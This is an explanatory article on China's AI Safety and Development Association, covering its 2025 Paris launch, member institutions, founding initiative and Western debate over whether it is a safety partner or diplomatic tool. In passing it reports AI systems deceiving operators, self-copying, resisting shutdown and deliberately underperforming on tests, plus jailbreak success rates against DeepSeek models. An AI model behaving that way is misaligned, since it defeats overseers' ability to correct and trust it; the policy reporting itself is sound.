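# How Western researchers and analysts have judged the China AI Safety and Development Association

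## What the association is and how it came to be launched in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its organisers introduced it publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Some Western researchers and policy analysts see it as a partner for technical exchange on the dangers of advanced AI, others see it as a body that China created mainly for diplomacy, and many hold parts of both views.

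### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks, though the term is used loosely. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (November 2024), Elmgren and Guest cited the European Union's AI Office as the outlier. It represents the EU when the institutes meet, even though it has regulatory powers and does almost no research.

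The United States and Britain announced the first two AI safety institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told the summit on 1 November that the United States would set one up, Rappler reported. The next day Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months learning to evaluate the most capable models, into a permanent institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

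The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three functions for Britain's institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The early evaluations were to cover abilities that help people misuse AI (in cybercrime or weapons work, for instance), harms to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

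The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its tasks leaned towards standards. The US Department of Commerce (2023) said it would work on standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. It would also work with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations". Both governments have since renamed their institutes. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

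Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation to the Bletchley summit. China signed the summit's declaration but did not announce an AI safety institute. The declaration warned of potentially catastrophic harm from frontier AI and promised support for an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research. A few weeks before the summit, Beijing had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

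### The International Network and China's absence

The institutes began to link up at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Chinese representatives came to Seoul, but China did not sign the statement. Raimondo launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the same summit, and its members first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the meeting lists ten founding members, with the United States as chair: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

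The founders agreed to work together on safety research, good testing practice, common ways to interpret test results, and sharing information with countries outside the group. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run one joint test, which examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, a type of hallucination and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

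It is still unclear why China was missing. Shortly before the Paris summit, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, collected the guesses that observers had been making in private. One was that China had been slow to set up an institute, either because of friction inside its bureaucracy or because it had no precedent for such a body. DigiChina thought that the lack of an institute did at least partly keep China out. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenya and Australia were invited even though, as Elmgren and Guest noted, they had no institute in November 2024 either. A signature in Seoul was not essential, since Kenya had not signed.

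Another guess was that the organisers did not want China there, and some public statements by American officials fit this. The day after the Seoul summit opened, Raimondo told Shapiro (2024), in an interview for the US radio network NPR, that Washington was "beginning with our like-minded countries". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, sent the San Francisco meeting a recorded speech about not letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. The Chinese delegation in Paris also saw the network as an American attempt to standardise model testing within the West and leave China outside, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose writer attended several side events there. Yet Raimondo also told Shapiro that the United States ultimately wanted as many countries as possible to take part, and she named nuclear weapons and bioterrorism as areas where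 it and China could agree. In September 2024 she was "still trying to figure out" which other scientists might come, as ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* quotes her. In the end, individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions.

The remaining guess was that Chinese officials feared a snub. Elmgren and Guest wrote that China would be embarrassed if it built an institute on a Western model to join a Western-led club and was then turned away. They added that following a trend set by London and Washington would conflict with China's ambition to lead in AI governance. The fear of a snub is compatible with the idea that the organisers wanted China out, since that would give officials a reason to expect one.

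### From a conference panel to rival bids

Support within China for an AI safety institute had been growing for months. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), is the fullest account. They wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They found no immediate sign that China might set up an institute until June 2024, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory, held its yearly conference. The American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea there during a panel on AI safety, and several of the Chinese panellists responded favourably. In July two senior Tsinghua University scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, argued publicly that China should have an institute and join the growing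 network of such bodies.

The Communist Party's leadership gave the subject its most authoritative endorsement that same month. The Third Plenum, a meeting at which the leadership sets out its economic and social plans for the next five years, adopted a decision that included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision system". The goal appeared in a passage on large threats to public safety, alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. The decision did not specify which AI risks the goal referred to. The official explainer covered jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", while a senior official from Jiangsu Province, writing in the *People's Daily*, called for research on frontier safety technology and on the controllability of general-purpose models. Nothing in the decision required a new institute, though some readers took it as a hint that one was coming.

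More would-be AI safety institutes then appeared. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, reports that Shanghai set up a local AI safety and governance laboratory in July and that Beijing followed in September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Concordia AI had seen no news of the Shanghai laboratory since. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with Britain's institute in October. Elmgren and Guest thought it was seeking promotion to the national level. They suspected that people in the party and government were also manoeuvring over where a national institute would sit, who would staff it and what its purpose would be.

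The name China eventually used was already in circulation. Zeng Yi, the scientist who heads Beijing-AISI, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", roughly analogous to an AISI. DigiChina found a website with the same Chinese name that the Internet Archive had first captured that September. The site listed no people or organisations. In early November, experts in Beijing were still remarking that China had not announced its institute.

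Foreign institutes that wanted to talk to China in these months had to work out for themselves whom to approach. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* was written to help them. Elmgren and Guest published it in October 2024 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They searched open sources for government-linked Chinese bodies that did work like that of the British and American institutes, sorted the work into technical research and evaluation, standards, and international cooperation, and picked out five bodies as the most promising:

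- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for evaluations;
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation;
- TC260, a committee of the national standards body, for standards;
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, for international cooperation;
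- BAAI, also for international cooperation.

In their November article, the two researchers thought a future Chinese institute might bring such bodies together in a consortium, which is more or less what happened. Of the five, all except TC260 are either members of the association or part of a member.

### The launch

The first public traces of the association appeared just before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. DigiChina came across a new English-only website with many dead links, where the association said it represented China in dialogue with AI safety bodies around the world. The official list of side events described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

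The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, two of the institutions behind the association, organised the launch on 11 February. The Tsinghua institute's own report, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), counts more than 60 experts, over 150 on-site registrations and an online audience above 140,000. Western organisations represented at the event included the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

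Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute, chaired the meeting. He linked the association to the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and said it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with AISIs elsewhere. Andrew Yao described a boom in Chinese safety research. Other Chinese speakers covered draft AI legislation, technical standards, paths to human-level AI, and uses of AI in farming and medicine. Two of the foreign guests spoke about extreme risks. Tegmark wanted powerful systems to pass safety standards before release, as drugs and nuclear plants must, and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing loss of control depends on coordination among the countries at the frontier of AI development.

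Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the association's best-known advocate, spoke elsewhere, at a Tony Blair Institute forum on 10 February, according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) from CISS, the Tsinghua security studies centre she leads. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, which followed in the *South China Morning Post*, Fu (2025) wrote that the new body was "equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes" and had government support. The exact meaning of that claim remains unclear.

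### Members and leading figures

The association has no building or laboratory of its own, and in its first year outsiders could find no dedicated staff or budget. It consists of its members, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorts the eight founders into three kinds.

| Member | Kind | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University or research institute | The association's address and telephone number are here |
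| Peking University | University or research institute | Has a laboratory for aligning AI systems with human values |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | University or research institute | Zeng Yi is a professor here |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Develops advanced AI; its yearly conference includes a safety forum |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models |
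| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Andrew Yao leads it |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Government-affiliated think tank | Evaluates models; has a leading role in the AI industry's main alliance |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Government-affiliated think tank | Serves government and industry bodies, among them the China Semiconductor Industry Association |

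CCID is a surprising member because, although it sits under the industry ministry like CAICT, it has little connection to AI in particular. Singer and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for its presence. It may handle coordination and support, as it does for industry associations, or it may be there to speak for development among members who lean towards safety. Notably, neither Beijing-AISI nor its Shanghai rival is a member, although the association is connected to the Beijing body through Zeng Yi. In July 2026 the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) still named the same eight as initiators.

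The association had not announced a director when it launched. Its website listed ten experts but not their roles. Accounts of its origins focus on four people, three of them at Tsinghua.

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Born in Shanghai, he grew up in Taiwan, studied in the United States and later returned to China, where he founded a famous undergraduate class whose graduates lead several Chinese AI companies.

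Graduates of the Yao Class work at some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks. He gives similar warnings in China, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

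Xue Lan supplies the policy expertise. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the advisory body under the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms called for AI to remain under human control at all times. He, Yao and many Western scientists co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks.

Fu Ying was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry, and her centre at Tsinghua has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Singer and colleagues noticed that the association's website did not mention her, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers by the same three researchers, describes her as the association's main public spokesperson.

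Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He sat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council on the technology's risks. He also signed the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The founding initiative

At the launch the association circulated an Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese. It makes six proposals:

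1. A global framework for AI safety with the United Nations as the central platform and a active role for the world's AI safety institutes, so that countries can keep track of the most advanced systems and curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
2. Cooperation against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. Cooperation against the gravest risks: scientific consensus on risks and red lines, early warning of systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and more spending on safety research.
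4. Transparent and accountable cooperation, in which research bodies, companies and governments share information on standards, regulation and technology.
5. Joint technical work, through international research networks, expert panels to identify and assess risks, and the exchange of safety research and tools.
6. Help for developing countries with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing.

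The English and Chinese versions differ in places. The third proposal refers to "early warning thresholds" in English, which suggests defined levels of danger, but only to giving early warning in Chinese. The preamble's praise for countries' willingness to cooperate refers to "AI safety and governance" in English and to AI development and safety governance in Chinese.

### The name

The association's name shows the same difference. In Chinese it is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the order may be deliberate, with safety first for foreign audiences and development first at home. They suspect that "association" was chosen to avoid confusion with the International Network. The English name varied at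 first. Fu called it a "Network", and the organisers' report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline but "Safety and Development" further down.

*Anquan* (安全), the word translated as "safety", is harder to render in English because it also means security, and it is the usual word in the Chinese for "national security" and "cybersecurity". DigiChina points out that a balance between development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so a Chinese body with both words in its name is following official usage. The association's own English is inconsistent. The initiative's fifth proposal refers to "AI security research networks", though the Chinese uses *anquan* there as it does everywhere else. Chinese policy thinking about AI *anquan* also has its own history, and CAICT published a framework for it in 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit.

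## The view that it is a partner worth working with

The Carnegie paper of June 2025 is still the fullest case for working with the association. Singer and colleagues concluded from their interviews and Chinese documents that the association's creation was a "significant victory" for a group of Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. They call these experts policy entrepreneurs, meaning well-connected advocates who push an idea until a government adopts it.

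Analysts who favor working with the association describe its views as a minority position in Chinese AI policy, and do not claim that it has persuaded the Chinese government. They suspect that the government backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions. Their argument can therefore hold even if one is quite cynical about the Chinese state. But it does require that the experts mean what they say, that the association is a useful way to reach them, and that ideas from abroad can influence Chinese practice.

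### What the leaders have said

Some of the association's leading figures were discussing how to control AI before any country had an AI safety institute to imitate. Fu Ying led the writing of principles in 2019 that included keeping AI safe and controllable, and Xue Lan chaired the body that produced the 2021 norms on human control. Singer and colleagues add that Xue signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that treats AI safety as a global public good.

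Zeng Yi has given the bluntest warnings, and they feature heavily in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. In a March 2024 interview, he said that a superintelligence would see people the way people see ants.

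Andrew Yao has kept up his warnings since the launch. In June 2025 he said that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough. A month later he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that human-level AI was arriving faster than expected and lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

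One suspicion is that Chinese experts say these things for a foreign audience. Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about the risks in China. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* disputes this with the public record of three scientists. Huang Tiejun chairs BAAI and Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, both members of the association. The third, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, is a founder of the AI field in China.

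The essay acknowledges that such a record has limits as evidence, because Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines and some repeat a message on instruction. Others may talk about safety because it makes them look like farsighted members of a global technical elite. But experts have considerable room to speak their minds where the leadership has not settled on a line. Most of the statements in the essay were also made in Chinese, many in speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to fool foreigners.

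This is a better answer to the suspicion about Huang and Zhou than about the association's diplomats. Fu Ying announced the association abroad and in an English-language newspaper. In her article she called for the great AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks even while they compete, but she ended by defending open-source models, a field in which Chinese developers are among the leaders. In that defence she was disputing the warnings of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. She may well believe both parts, though the second also suits Chinese industry.

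Sincerity alone would not make the association effective, as Huang's record shows. He wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He has since said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, and called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development. Yet BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, according to the essay, while Zhou's laboratory has become one of the most active in China.

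The thinking is uneven too. A 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote proposed evolutionary algorithms as a "feasible route" to giving advanced AI human values, and in the next paragraph called a similar use of them extremely difficult. Foreign researchers who want technical exchange would need better thinking than this from a partner.

Singer and colleagues have a partial reply. They never expected much from the association as an organisation, and thought its real effect would come through the added influence of its members and experts. Its launch had given these people political capital, but whether they could use it at home was "definitively unanswered", the three researchers wrote in June 2025. They named the World AI Conference in July as an early test. In AI Frontiers that October, they reported well-attended panels with foreign experts on subjects such as technical verification, which many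 in the audience had probably never encountered. They also wrote that the association had so far taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

### The founding text and a single point of contact

The association's founding initiative partly supports the optimistic reading. Its "early warning thresholds" are weak evidence because they appear only in the English version, but both versions refer to catastrophic and existential risks to humans. Such references were no longer standard by early 2025. When France and India announced their own institutes that January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Singer and colleagues therefore see the association as a return to the concerns of the first institutes.

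Still, the initiative consists of proposals to the world at large. It gives the eight members no specific task and Chinese developers no duty.

The practical argument is that the association makes it easier for foreign institutes to find the right person to talk to. In 2024 a foreign institute had to choose among five bodies that IAPS had identified, each suited to a different kind of work. Now it has a single point of contact. Singer and colleagues call this a "docking point" and think it could help even if the association adds no capacity of its own. The association has at least begun to convene people. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, it organised a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure in July 2026.

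Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) suggested a more specific use for the association in their *Foreign Affairs* article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. Their argument starts from American self-interest. A person anywhere could use a Chinese model to help design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and Chinese models are easier to misuse. Standard methods of getting around safeguards drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American systems.

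The two governments had tried to talk about such risks in Geneva in May 2024. Knight and Singer argue that the talks failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They propose bringing in people who understand the technology and are close to the government but not part of it, such as the association's experts. They add that cooperation won't be worth much unless China builds up its own capacity for testing models.

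Better-qualified participants would fix the mismatch of expertise but would not change what Beijing wants. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that the Chinese side went to Geneva hoping to get export controls lifted, and he rejects any exchange of chips for safety promises. He thinks the prospects have improved because China has begun to invest in safety, citing Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks.

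A single point of contact is also less useful if it cannot act for everyone who matters. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names at least eight Chinese bodies with a part in AI governance, including the internet regulator, the industry and foreign ministries, the Ministry of State Security and the army. The association might introduce a foreign institute to researchers at CAICT or Tsinghua, but it is less likely to be able to arrange an introduction to the security ministry. The US government has much the same problem, with nine agencies or groups of agencies on the Asia Society's list and none clearly in charge of model evaluation.

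### How safety ideas spread without a treaty

In the Carnegie paper, Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about safety can cross borders without a treaty if experts in each country adapt them to local institutions and interests. This is the paper's most original argument, because many people who worry about catastrophic risk assume that rival powers will need a binding agreement.

The association is their first example. Britain and the United States invented the AI safety institute. Chinese experts came across the idea at Bletchley and in meetings with foreign colleagues, then built a version that suited Chinese politics, though no treaty required them to. They linked existing institutions in a network, as Canada, France and India had done, so the government did not have to choose among them.

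Their other example is a set of company promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. That December, a Chinese industry alliance issued commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones, and seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

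The language of the safety commitments spread easily, but it is more doubtful that companies acted on it. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. Compliance was also patchy elsewhere.

Knight and Singer add a case from biology in which China did write the borrowed standards into law. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to make them resistant to HIV. The Chinese government at first hailed the work, but punished him after an outcry from scientists around the world. It then outlawed unauthorised editing of the human germline, the cells that pass genes to offspring, and set up a national ethics committee. Many of China's rules now match those of Europe and North America, "at least on paper".

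The comparison is useful, but it makes the association look more powerful than it is. The state wrote the gene-editing rules into law after a scandal at home. The association cannot make law, and China has had no comparable scandal over AI. But Singer and colleagues expect a major incident would quickly shift official attention from promoting AI to managing its risks, and a group of experts with proposals ready would then be in a good position.

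The argument itself implies another limit on cooperation, since Singer and colleagues write that safety ideas cross borders when they "complement rather than challenge national interests". Better tests for dangerous abilities easily meet that condition, because no government wants a model it does not understand. A measure that would slow Chinese developers but not their American rivals does not meet it, and people usually want a treaty for that kind of measure.

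Matt Sheehan, who runs Carnegie's China AI work with Singer, has turned a similar idea into a policy he calls "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each country to reduce risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Contact between them would help each side learn how to test models and see what the other is doing, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan concedes that this might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. He does not mention the association, so his article supports talking to Chinese experts in general more than it supports this channel.

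### The association as a sign that China would coordinate

MIRI goes further and cites the association as evidence that Chinese leaders want to coordinate on AI. The memo collects statements to answer a common objection to MIRI's proposed halt, which is that China would never join. One of the twelve entries in the July 2026 version presents the association as "China's own AI safety institute", quotes its website on the importance of AI governance to the future of humanity, and lists Xue, Zeng and Yao among its leaders.

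That version wrongly dates the association's founding to June 2025, though DigiChina had described the association as early as 6 February. The mistake may come from the Carnegie paper, which appeared in June and which the memo cites for the association's leadership. MIRI had corrected the date to February by its update of 13 October 2026. The correction matters little to the argument, but the memo still places Yao's warning about deceptive models "not long after" the founding, though it came four months later.

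The larger weakness is that the entries are not independent. One is about the association itself, two are about Zeng alone, a fourth quotes him and Xue on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, and a fifth quotes Fu Ying's deputy at Tsinghua. So nearly half of the memo's evidence about China comes from the small group of experts whose influence is in question.

The other seven entries carry more authority because they come from state leaders, ministries, diplomats and a summit declaration. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". At the previous year's conference, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". These are real signs of willingness to talk, but none comes close to an offer to halt anything.

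MIRI cites the association to help show that a binding agreement is possible, while Singer and colleagues at Carnegie value it partly because they think safety can improve without one.

### Whether statements abroad bind anyone at home

Some people who want China to do more on safety doubt that speeches help much. The LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that Beijing should make its leading AI companies write and follow safety policies like those of Western developers, and predicts that American leaders will not take Premier Li Qiang's speeches seriously until it does. This objection applies more strongly to the association, which has far less authority than the premier.

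The association's defenders can reply that similar language now appears within China. Singer and colleagues point to an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. They take this as a sign that the association's experts might be influencing China's leaders.

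More such language followed in September 2026. The standards committee TC260 wrote that AI showed a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" and might develop faster than people can anticipate or control, according to MIRI's updated memo. The committee also discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly on tests. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

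This is good evidence that concern about AI risk has an audience in China, but weaker evidence that the association has influence. TC260 is not a member, and the party set the goal of an AI safety supervision system seven months before the Paris launch. Chinese officials also may not share the scientists' fears of extinction. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

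Sheehan responds that talks can be useful even if neither side believes the other's promises. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a risk seriously, the Americans cannot simply accept the claim. But over the course of a dialogue, they can often tell whether the Chinese side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan admits that this does not guarantee action, and he would walk away if Chinese officials turned out to want only looser chip controls.

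*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, adds an argument for starting talks before anyone knows whether they will lead anywhere. It examines earlier attempts to share safety technology for nuclear weapons, such as locks that prevent unauthorised use. A history of contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, while the lack of one hindered US sharing with China and with Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. RAND infers that serious cooperation on AI safety later may require some engagement now, if the nuclear experience carries over to AI at all.

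## The view that it is mainly a diplomatic instrument

The mildest sceptical judgement of the association is that it exists mainly to represent China abroad, which even its defenders at Carnegie accept. A stronger one is that it is a loose list of institutions with little substance of its own. The strongest is that it wins China a place in international discussions of AI safety without requiring any Chinese developer to change anything.

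### A seat at the table

Before the association had held its first event, DigiChina saw it as a bid for standing. The subtitle of its article of 6 February 2025 described China as using the association "to take a seat at the table" after missing the start of the International Network. DigiChina thought the association might help China gain acceptance at later summits and even membership of the network. But it did not expect opponents of Chinese participation to give up, especially after DeepSeek's latest models had heightened the sense of competition. Elmgren and Guest had noticed the same ambition in November 2024. Chinese officials often call for the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, but they had shown a clear preference for keeping a place in smaller, Western-led groups.

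Sheehan gives the most direct account of the motive in a footnote to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, published after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026. He writes that China did not want to miss the network's first meeting in San Francisco, but foreign contacts in AI policy told the Chinese side it had no chance of an invitation without a safety institute of its own. Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create one.

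Sheehan relies partly on unnamed sources. If the organisers did set this condition, they waived it for Kenya and Australia. But the account is plausible, and it allows for more than one motive. Officials wanted an invitation, experts wanted a safety body, and the association gave both groups some of what they wanted.

Singer and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the government in June 2025, writing that its support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". China's leaders had signalled some concern about AI safety, but their immediate priority was economic growth. For them the association was a "passport to important conversations" about what might become the most important technology of the century. The three researchers inferred this from the association's design and Beijing's other policies, and they word it cautiously. They also note that the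 Chinese government usually prefers to discuss AI at the UN, but here it backed a body meant for talks with institutes that Western governments had invented, which fits less well with a cynical reading.

The three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that by October 2025 China had created "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Some observers had expected the party's plan for an AI safety supervision system to lead to an institute that tests models domestically.

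### A loose list of institutions

The bluntest criticism of the association's substance came from Patrick Zhang, a former Chinese diplomat who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs. Zhang spent eleven years in China's foreign ministry and led its international negotiations on rules for cyberspace until 2021. In *About Geotechnopolitics*, he describes himself as an analyst at a global technology company, which he doesn't name, and a fellow of Chinese think tanks. He writes in English, but his is not a Western judgement, and it is hard to attribute to hostility towards Beijing.

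After returning from Paris, Zhang wrote in Geopolitechs that the association was "not even a concrete organization" but a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. It had gathered nearly all of China's top AI research institutions under one name, but he thought its significance was questionable if it did no more than that and had no clear agenda, authority or resources. He expected it to represent China in talks with foreign institutes but not to test models any time soon, because testing would depend on China's complicated system of AI regulation.

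According to CISS, Fu Ying gave the official explanation at the Paris forum, saying that China had chosen a network over an institute so that everyone could take part and share knowledge. Zhang's explanation for the loose form is less flattering. Zhang suspected that no Chinese institution had clear leadership on AI safety, and that the government either had not decided on its approach or was content to leave things as they were. Both explanations may be right, since an undecided government has good reason to let everyone take part.

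Zhang was writing soon after the launch, when any new body would have looked insubstantial, but Sheehan was not much more impressed in 2026. He calls the association a "first-pass attempt" at a safety institute and considers it not really equivalent to the British or American one in design or mandate. He writes that several of its members and leading figures are important in Chinese AI policy, but that it is unclear whether the association gives them any power they did not already have.

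In his article, Sheehan recommends Chinese counterparts for American officials on a range of AI subjects, and the association is not among them. For the testing of advanced models, he suggests the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The omission is only weak evidence, because he was thinking about talks between governments and the association is not formally part of the Chinese government. But he describes a general problem that applies to the association. The Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, and those with power often have little experience of such talks or little interest in them.

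China has set up other large AI bodies with vague tasks. In November 2024 the internet regulator introduced a 170-member AI committee at its World Internet Conference. The members included representatives of IBM, SAP and Cisco. The committee was meant to establish standards and security protocols, but its agenda was still unclear in April 2025, according to *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), a report for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands.

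### Standing without obligations

The strongest sceptical judgement is that the association serves Beijing very well, because China gains recognition as a responsible power while Chinese companies carry on as before. Singer and colleagues themselves describe much of this, writing that the association makes China an engaged participant in global discussions without imposing binding safety requirements that could make its developers less competitive.

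Qiao-Franco and van Beek see a similar pattern in China's AI diplomacy as a whole, and explain it by fear as well as ambition. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Chinese leaders worry that Western countries are trying to contain China. China introduced its own resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly in July 2024, less than four months after the Assembly adopted an American-led one. The American text emphasised human rights, while the Chinese one called for "an open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment". China also supports a new UN body for AI, but has said so little about the body's powers that the two researchers doubt China is ready for binding treaties. China has since founded an intergovernmental body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

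The association has no legal power, but this does not set it apart from Britain's institute, which is not a regulator either. China also has a regulator that can keep a model off the market, though its tests have concentrated on political content.

The wording of the founding initiative is harder to explain as a search for approval, because it included warnings of catastrophic and existential risks at a summit where the US vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". But its drafters may have expected a different audience. Zhang reports that many Chinese attendees felt the tone had moved from safety towards development and innovation, and that Vance's criticism of European-style regulation shocked some of them.

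### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open-source models

Fu Ying's article in the *South China Morning Post* provides some of the best evidence for the sceptics' view. Fu sorts concerns about AI safety into three levels: the risks of present applications, the risks of future systems, and "geopolitical interference", by which she mainly means American efforts to block China's technological progress. On this reasoning, American restrictions on Chinese technology are themselves a safety problem, a conclusion that suits the Chinese government because it wants the restrictions lifted.

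The article ends with open-source models, which Fu had discussed with Yoshua Bengio on a panel in Paris two days earlier. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes the exchange as heated. Fu thanked Bengio for his "very, very long" International AI Safety Report and said the Chinese translation ran to around 400 pages and she had not finished it.

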